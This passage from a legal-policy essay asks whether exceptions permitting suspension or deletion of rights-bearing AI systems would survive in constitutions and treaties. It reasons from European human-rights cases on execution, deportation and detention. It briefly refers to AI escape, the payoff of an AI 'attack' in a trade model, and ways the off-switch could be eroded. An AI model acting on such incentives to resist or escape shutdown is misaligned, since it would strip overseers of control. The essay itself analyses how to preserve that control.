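Whether a right or limit lasted may have depended partly on whether it was written into the constitution, who decided what it meant, and whether the people it affected could sue or find political allies.

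| Rule | Where it stood | Who controlled its meaning | Could the people affected sue or find allies? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal from a public job without a prior hearing | Statute | Federal judges | They could sue, and unions supported them | Courts removed the limit |
| Loss of citizenship for voting abroad | Statute based on an implied power | Federal judges | They could sue | Courts removed the limit |
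| Forced labour as a punishment | Constitutional text | Mainly legislatures, which define crimes | They could sue, but most could not vote | The limit lasted, and states widened it |
| State power to amend company charters | Charters, statutes and state constitutions | Legislatures, within limits set by judges | Companies could sue and had money for politics | The limit lasted, but companies gained separate rights |
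| Right to abortion | Judges' reading of "liberty" | Federal judges | They could sue and had many allies and opponents | The Court withdrew the right |

The first difference fits these cases fairly well. The punishment exception, which was written into the constitution, lasted, while limits based only on a statute or an implied power did not.

Quarantine has survived as a limit on liberty although the Constitution does not mention it. The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, forbids states to deny the vote because of race and has no exceptions. Southern states still used force, fraud, poll taxes and literacy tests to keep nearly all Black citizens from voting for decades. Clear wording helps, but it didn't protect people whom the government was determined to exclude.

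#### Putting the exception in the text

As with a statute, the drafters' safest choice would be to put the safety exception in the same provision as the right. Courts could then interpret the exception but not strike it down as a violation of the right.

The wording would also affect how far judges could move the limit. Levinson and Sachs observe that Americans have mostly left the basic structure of their government alone, including the length of officials' terms, while the meaning of rights such as free speech and equality has changed greatly. This suggests that "an operator may suspend an AI person for up to 14 days before a hearing" would be more stable than "an operator may take reasonable measures", because a court would find it hard to interpret 14 days as a different length of time.

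A fixed number in a constitution can also be hard to correct. Levinson and Sachs doubt that Americans starting afresh would give every state the same number of senators, but the rule is now extremely hard to remove. A 14-day limit would be too long if AI systems became so fast that 14 days was equivalent to years for them, and too short if they became so complex that investigators needed three months. In either case, the country would be stuck with it. Drafters could put the power to suspend first and investigate later in the constitution and leave the exact period to a statute, although this would let a government lengthen the period until suspension became permanent. A maximum period in the constitution would prevent that but allow less flexibility.

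#### Who gets to interpret it?

Wealth would help an AI influence how judges read the safety exception, even if every judge was honest. Suppose one large company's AI systems are suspended 200 times a year. The company can accept 199 of those suspensions and appeal only the one in which an engineer mistook a routine backup for an escape and shut down a hospital's records for a week. The court might then require independent confirmation before any suspension, and even an engineer facing a real escape would have to wait for it.

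Governments can also choose which cases reach a ruling. They might defend the exception only when a system has done something frightening, and restart any other system before its lawyer can obtain a ruling. Over time, judges would rule mostly on alarming cases and might get used to deferring to officials.

A specialised tribunal that reviewed every suspension would understand them more accurately than a supreme court that heard only a few appeals. But constitutional questions would still reach the supreme court, where one new judge could change the answer. Companies and AI systems with money would therefore have a strong interest in judicial appointments, as would people who feared that the court would soon make shutdown impossible.

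#### Lawsuits and allies

Rights that let an AI trade would give it allies. Salib and Goldstein argue that contracts leave both sides better off, whereas a bare protection from shutdown helps the AI at people's expense. The port scheduler's customers, suppliers and insurers would lose money if it stopped, so they might defend its rights as pensioners defend Social Security. A research model with only a right not to be deleted would have few supporters beyond people who sympathised with it.

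A safety exception to a wealthy AI's right to trade is more likely to become too narrow than too wide, because so many people would profit from keeping the system running. The opposite is true if an AI has only a right not to be deleted, since few people would lose anything when officials abused the exception.

The safety exception would need defenders, but most of the people it protects would hardly notice it. It would make millions of people slightly safer, while a few companies would each save a great deal by weakening it. Levinson and Sachs describe an exception that gained powerful defenders by accident. When Congress exempted existing coal-fired power stations from strict rules in the 1970 Clean Air Act, it created an industry group with a strong interest in keeping the exemption. That group then obstructed later rules on pollution and climate change. A legislature could deliberately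 create a group with an interest in keeping the safety exception by making insurers pay for harm that AI systems cause. The insurers would then lose money if courts made dangerous systems too hard to stop.

A government could also weaken the defenders of AI rights before widening the safety exception. In 2011 Wisconsin's legislature sharply restricted public employees' unions but spared the ones that had endorsed the governor. Within two years, the share of the state's public employees with union representation fell from 53.4 to 37.6 percent. A government that disliked AI rights might forbid AI systems to pay for lawyers or political campaigns, but exempt systems whose owners supported the government. Hardly anyone could then enforce AI systems' rights, even though the text of those rights would be unchanged.

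Corporate backers would be unreliable allies for an AI, for the same reason that a developer would be an unreliable guardian. A company would want a narrow safety exception for regulators and a wide one for itself. Its lawyers could argue that courts should examine government shutdowns strictly but defer to an owner's technical judgement. If they succeeded, regulators could not stop a profitable system in time, and an owner could leave an unprofitable one in storage without good evidence that it was dangerous.

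Drafters could reduce this risk by applying the same standard to owners and regulators, and by funding a representative for every system through a levy on all AI operators. A research model with no income could then challenge its suspension, and judges would see ordinary cases as well as those that rich companies chose to appeal. The constitution would also have to require the levy, because otherwise a legislature that wanted fewer challenges could stop collecting it.

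## Would safety exceptions survive if AI rights entered a treaty?

No known treaty gives AI systems rights, and no negotiations on one had come to light by December 2026. Existing treaties and drafts aim to protect people from AI. The Council of Europe, a regional organisation whose conventions other states can also join, began talks on the first binding AI treaty in spring 2022 and opened it for signature in September 2024, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). States that ratify it must ensure that AI development and use respect their human rights commitments, according to the same report. A news summary, *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, adds that they must shut down or otherwise restrain systems that threaten human rights. More than 50 experts contributed to a proposed "Munich Convention", which also concerns human rights and is presented in Globethics'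 *Promoting and advancing human rights in global AI ecosystems* (2026).

Alexander and Simon mention only the possibility of a treaty on AI persons' right to exist. They would base its protection against deletion on many countries' bans on capital punishment, so the treaty history of the death penalty is probably the nearest precedent for a deletion exception. For suspension, the nearest precedent is the treaty law on detention. These precedents concern humans, so they can suggest what might happen to AI rights only by analogy.

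### How a treaty changes

A legislature can amend a safety exception in its own statute by itself, but changing the text of a treaty requires the agreement of many governments. In 2004 the Council of Europe opened a protocol for signature to help the European Court of Human Rights deal with its backlog of cases. Every member had to ratify it before it could take effect, and Russia held it up until 2010.

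Governments often avoid this problem with an optional protocol, an extra treaty that binds only the states that join it. The original text stays unchanged, although some states have promised more.

Courts and committees still have to apply the original text. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the rules for interpreting treaties, tells them to take account of what states have done since signing, if that conduct shows agreement about what the treaty means. The European Court of Human Rights also treats the European Convention on Human Rights as a "living instrument", which it interprets in the light of present-day conditions. An exception can therefore lose its force even if its wording stays the same. A parliament that objects to the new reading can't reverse it by passing a statute. It has to persuade the court or the other governments, or leave the treaty.

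### The death penalty exception

Article 2 of the European Convention, signed in 1950, protects the right to life but lets a state execute someone whom a court has sentenced to death for a crime that carries that penalty. Article 3 bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, with no exceptions.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Soering case* of 1989 concerned Jens Soering, a young German whom Britain was holding for extradition to Virginia to be tried for murdering his girlfriend's parents. The prosecutor intended to seek the death penalty and promised only to tell the judge that Britain opposed it. Amnesty International argued that Western Europe had so thoroughly abandoned executions that Article 3 should forbid them.

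The Court accepted that general abolition of the death penalty could show that states had agreed to drop the exception. But in 1983 those states had written Protocol No. 6, an optional ban on the death penalty in peacetime, and only 13 had ratified it. Since they had used the normal method of amendment and let each state decide when to join, the Court concluded that the exception still stood. It therefore could not read Article 3 as a general ban on executions, because that would have nullified the wording of Article 2.

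Soering still won because the Court ruled that a long wait on Virginia's death row would be inhuman, given his age and mental state. Britain sent him to Virginia only after the American authorities agreed not to try him for capital murder. The exception allowed states to execute people, but the way they made prisoners wait for execution could still violate the treaty.

In 1999 a Turkish court sentenced Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of a Kurdish armed group, to death. Turkey later abolished the death penalty and commuted his sentence. By 2003, 43 of the Council of Europe's 44 members had abolished executions in peacetime, and Russia had suspended them. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights agreed that peacetime executions were now seen as unacceptable under Article 2, but it did not firmly conclude whether Article 3 now banned the death penalty in general. By then states had opened Protocol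 No. 13, which bans the death penalty in wartime as well, but 16 had not yet ratified it.

The European Court of Human Rights decided Öcalan's case on a narrower ground. It reasoned that because an execution is irreversible, only the most rigorous standards of fairness could prevent an arbitrary killing, and his trial had fallen well short of them. It held that imposing a death sentence after such a trial was itself inhuman treatment. In a separate opinion, Judge Lech Garlicki objected that this was not the best occasion for judicial restraint.

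The Court went further in *Al-Saadoon and Mufdhi v. the United Kingdom* (2010, reproduced on lagen.nu). British forces in Iraq had detained two men on suspicion of killing two British soldiers and handed them to an Iraqi court that could sentence them to death. By 2010, 42 states had ratified Protocol No. 13, and only Azerbaijan and Russia had not signed it. The Court found that these figures and the states' consistent refusal to execute anyone were "strongly indicative" that Article 2 now prohibited the death penalty in all circumstances. Article 2's wording, which allowed the death penalty, therefore no longer prevented the Court from treating execution as inhuman under Article 3.

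Britain argued that it had no choice because its legal authority to hold the men ran out at midnight on 31 December 2008, but the Court rejected this defence. According to the European Database of Asylum Law's summary, *Al-Saadoon and Mufdhi v. the United Kingdom*, a state may not make an agreement with another state that conflicts with its duties under the Convention. In 2015 the Court applied its new reading of Article 2 to Russia, which had ratified neither protocol.

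The European Court of Human Rights treated an optional protocol against the death penalty as evidence that the Convention's death penalty exception still stood when 13 states had joined, but treated a later protocol as evidence that the exception had changed when nearly all had joined. The exception is still printed in Article 2, alongside the right to life. Placing an exception next to the right it limits is the safest course in a statute or a constitution, but in this treaty it protected the exception for only about half a century.

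Even so, the judges were following governments, almost all of which had stopped executing people before the Court treated the exception as no longer in effect. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who wants to keep an off-switch for AI, because governments would presumably keep using a suspension power they needed.

### The security exception for refugees

The 1951 Refugee Convention forbids states to return refugees to places where their life or freedom would be in danger because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a social group. Its exception resembles the safety exceptions scholars propose for AI. Refugees cannot claim this protection if there are reasonable grounds to consider them a danger to the country's security, or if they have a final conviction for a particularly serious crime and are a danger to the community.

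In *Chahal v. the United Kingdom* (1996), Britain wanted to deport Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh separatist, to India as a threat to national security. The European Court of Human Rights held, by 12 votes to 7, that Britain could not send him there while he faced a real risk of ill-treatment, however dangerous he might be. Article 3 of the European Convention contains no security exception, and the government could not rely on the one in the Refugee Convention instead. The seven dissenting judges would have let Britain weigh the danger he posed against the risk he faced.

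In *Saadi v. Italy* (2008), Italy wanted to deport Nassim Saadi to Tunisia, where a court had sentenced him in his absence to 20 years in prison for terrorism. Britain joined the case to argue that courts should weigh the danger a person poses against his risk of being tortured. All 17 judges rejected this test, reasoning that the danger a person poses has no bearing on whether another country will torture him.

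Governments still wanted to use the refugee exception, unlike the death penalty exception. It failed in these cases because a different treaty gave people a right with no exceptions and a court to enforce it. The refugee exception still applies in countries outside the European Convention, and in Europe when the threatened harm is not serious enough to count as ill-treatment.

An AI treaty could have the same problem. Suppose it let states delete a dangerous AI person, and a court later ruled that an older treaty's general ban on inhuman treatment also covered AI persons. The deletion exception would limit only the right in its own treaty, so it might not permit deletion under the older one. To rule this way, the court would first have to decide that an AI can suffer, or that inhuman treatment doesn't require suffering.

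### "Within the law" in the African Charter

Article 9 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights gives every individual the right to express opinions "within the law". A government could easily read those words as permission to limit the right however it likes, as Nigeria's military rulers did.

In 1993 Nigeria's government issued decrees that banned about ten newspapers and made it a crime to publish one without registering it. The registration board had complete discretion, and nobody could appeal a refusal. Another decree stopped the courts from questioning any of the decrees. In January 1994 armed police seized 50,000 copies of *TELL*, a magazine that had criticised the government. In a parallel case before the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, Nigeria argued that "within the law" meant current Nigerian law, not the country's constitution or any international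 standard.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights rejected that argument in *Media Rights Agenda v. Nigeria* (1998). It reasoned that the Charter's protection would be ineffective if national law could set the right aside, so any limit has to conform to the Charter. It also held that limits must be strictly proportionate and absolutely necessary.

The Commission condemned the board's unlimited discretion but did not object to regulation as such. Publishers had to pay 100,000 naira to register and deposit another 250,000 against future fines and damages, when the previous law had required only a bond of 500. The Commission thought these sums high but not clearly excessive. By analogy, a treaty that let AI persons operate "within the law" would probably allow a government to register the port scheduler and charge it a fee, but would probably not allow a minister to switch it off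 at will.

The ruling took five years, from the first complaint in September 1993 to the decision in October 1998, and was hard to enforce. The Commission can only make recommendations, and Nigeria had already ignored two of its own courts when they declared the registration decree void. An AI that a government had unlawfully suspended might stay off for years before an international body ruled against the suspension, and for years afterwards.

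### Grounds for detention that are still in use

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights lists six situations in which a state may lock someone up. They include imprisonment after a conviction, arrest on suspicion of a crime, detention before deportation, and the confinement of people with infectious diseases or serious mental disorders. The list has been in force since 1953. Governments still rely on it, and the European Court of Human Rights has mostly responded by adding safeguards.

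In *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979), which Alexander and Simon cite in a footnote, the Court considered the case of a man whom the Dutch authorities had kept in a psychiatric hospital for years. It held that a state needs objective medical evidence of a real disorder, that the disorder must be serious enough to justify confinement, and that confinement may last only as long as the disorder does. The man's detention met those conditions, but the Dutch courts had violated the Convention by renewing it without ever hearing him.

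*Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005) is a closer match for quarantining an AI. Swedish authorities kept a man with HIV under an isolation order for almost seven years and confined him for about 18 months of that time. The Court accepted that a state may isolate someone to stop a dangerous infection from spreading, but only as a last resort. Sweden lost because it had not shown that it had considered milder measures and found them insufficient.

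The same pattern appears in the cases that weakened the other two exceptions. Legislationline's *ECtHR Case-Law Ocalan v. Turkey (2005) (English)* (2005) records that Turkey detained Öcalan lawfully, but that he could not get a court to rule quickly on whether his detention was lawful. Turkey had also failed to bring him promptly before a judge, according to Statewatch's *European rights court condemns Turkey in Ocalan case (1)*. In *Chahal*, Britain had detained a man for more than six years while it tried to deport him. The Court allowed the detention but ruled that he should have had proper judicial review, and Parliament responded by creating a special tribunal that can examine secret evidence.

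State practice has even widened the grounds for detention. Article 5 does not list holding prisoners of war as a ground, but in *Hassan v. the United Kingdom* (2014) the Court ruled that Britain had not violated it by interning a man whom its troops had captured in Iraq. The Court reached this conclusion partly because states had regularly held prisoners of war without formally suspending Article 5. Four of the 17 judges dissented.

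The committee that monitors the disability rights convention opposes detaining people because of a mental disability and overriding their wishes through guardians, but the European Court still permits such detention. Governments have never come close to giving up detention as they gave up executions. They can also release and compensate someone they detained by mistake. These cases can't show which of these two facts did more to preserve detention, but both would apply to suspending an AI.

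### Can a state leave the treaty?

If a court interpreted a treaty as barring a government from shutting down AI systems, the government might try to withdraw. Its legal right to do so would depend mostly on whether the treaty had an exit clause.

| Treaty | May a state leave? | Notice required |
|---|---|---|
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | No, according to the Human Rights Committee | – |
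| Second Optional Protocol to the covenant, which abolishes the death penalty | No, according to the Human Rights Committee | – |
| First Optional Protocol to the covenant, which allows individual complaints | Yes | Three months |
| Convention against racial discrimination | Yes | One year |
| Refugee Convention | Yes | One year |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Yes, after five years as a party | Six months |

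In August 1997, North Korea gave notice that it was withdrawing from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR). According to Evatt in *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR*, this was the first such notice since the covenant came into force in 1976. The covenant has no exit clause, so the Human Rights Committee, which monitors it, had to decide what effect the notice had.

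The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 26 (61)* concludes that a state cannot withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. Under the customary rules in the Vienna Convention, a state may withdraw from such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. The Committee found that the drafters had left the clause out on purpose, since they had let states withdraw from one procedure within the covenant and from the complaints protocol negotiated alongside it. The convention against racial discrimination, adopted a year earlier, also had an exit clause. The Committee added that a treaty codifying universal human rights is not temporary by nature, and that the rights belong to the people living in a state's territory, who keep them when the government changes or the country breaks up.

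This comment, like the disability committee's on guardianship, does not bind states, and the Committee cannot force a state to comply. But North Korea resumed reporting to it and remains a party to the treaty.

States have found it easier to leave the supervision of a treaty than the treaty itself. Jamaica withdrew from the complaints protocol in 1998, and Trinidad and Tobago left for good in 2000, both in disputes over prisoners on death row. Both countries stayed in the covenant, so the prisoners kept their rights under it but could no longer complain to the Committee. A government could similarly leave AI persons with a right to exist that nobody outside the country could enforce.

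The Vienna Convention also lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee it. A government might claim that AI systems had become far more dangerous than anyone expected. That would be hard to argue if the treaty had a safety exception, since the exception would show that the drafters had thought about dangerous AI.

An exit clause would give an AI less reason to trust the treaty. If the port scheduler's rights depended entirely on a treaty that its government could leave on six months' notice, it could count on only about 550 from daily deals after the government gave notice, far less than the 5,000 that a successful attack is worth in Salib and Goldstein's trade model. A treaty with no exit would give it much better reason to trust the promise, but would make mistakes much harder for people to correct.

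### What might happen to separate exceptions for suspension and deletion

Suppose a treaty gives AI persons the right to keep running and not to be deleted, with separate exceptions for suspending and deleting a dangerous system. No court has interpreted such a treaty, so what follows is inference from the human cases.

The deletion exception looks more vulnerable. Deletion is irreversible, and the Court insisted on rigorous fairness in *Öcalan* because execution is too. REDRESS's *Al-Saadoon & Mufdhi v The United Kingdom (third party intervention)* notes that the Court also stressed "grave and irreversible harm" in that case. A court would probably begin by demanding something close to a criminal trial before any deletion. If suspension proved safe, states would have less need to delete AI persons and might well stop doing so. The court might then go further and conclude that they had agreed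 to give up deletion.

A ban on inhuman treatment would also be more likely to prohibit deleting an AI than suspending it. In *Al-Saadoon* the Court said that knowing the state is going to kill you must cause intense psychological suffering. A conscious AI awaiting deletion might suffer similarly, whereas a suspended AI, according to Alexander and Simon, would experience nothing.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI deletion would be abolished as the death penalty was in Europe. The Council of Europe required new members to stop executions and join Protocol No. 6, which partly explains the near-unanimity among its members. Nobody has put similar pressure on states over AI. A worldwide treaty might also include the United States and China, which still execute people, and their practice could keep an exception for deletion in place. Governments might also have stronger reasons to delete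 an AI than to execute a prisoner, because thieves can copy the weights of an AI kept in storage, a risk that imprisonment doesn't carry.

The suspension exception would probably survive with conditions, as the grounds for detention have. Courts might require technical evidence of danger, proof that milder measures would fail, a prompt hearing and regular reviews. Operators could meet most of these requirements after an emergency shutdown if the treaty let them act first, without considering every milder measure.

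Very long suspensions are more vulnerable to legal challenge, because a court might agree with Alexander and Simon that a permanent suspension amounts to deletion. In *Vinter v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court held that a life sentence is inhuman if the prisoner has no prospect of release and no possibility of review. It did not order anyone's release, and it accepted that a prisoner who remains dangerous may stay in prison. Under a similar rule, the port scheduler could remain off for decades if each review gave it a real chance of being restarted. If the government had stopped looking for a way to make it safe, a court might treat the suspension as a deletion.

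The most serious threat to the off-switch would be a ruling that suspension itself is inhuman treatment, because under *Saadi* the danger posed by the system would then be irrelevant. Such a ruling seems unlikely if the system feels nothing while it is off. Forced retraining is more likely to be ruled inhuman, because the system would wake up with values that other people had chosen for it. Drafters could reduce both risks by stating in the treaty that lawful suspension is not inhuman treatment. Explicit wording stopped the Court from using Article 3 against the death penalty in 1989, and it would probably work here for as long as governments kept suspending dangerous systems.

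A ban on deletion could also complicate international cooperation. Suppose the Rotterdam copy of the scheduler damages a port in a country that still deletes AI persons, and that country asks the Dutch government to hand over the weights. A court applying *Soering* and *Al-Saadoon* by analogy could forbid the transfer unless the other country reliably promised not to delete the copy. Without that promise, the Dutch government would have to store a dangerous system.

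Drafters could also set different exit rules for the two exceptions. A separate protocol might ban deletion and allow no withdrawal, like the covenant's protocol against the death penalty, while the main treaty let states leave after long notice. AI persons would know that no government could lawfully resume deletion, and states could still leave the main treaty if a court ruling made suspension unworkable. But if thieves kept stealing the weights of suspended systems, states in the protocol would have given up deletion, the only certain remedy.
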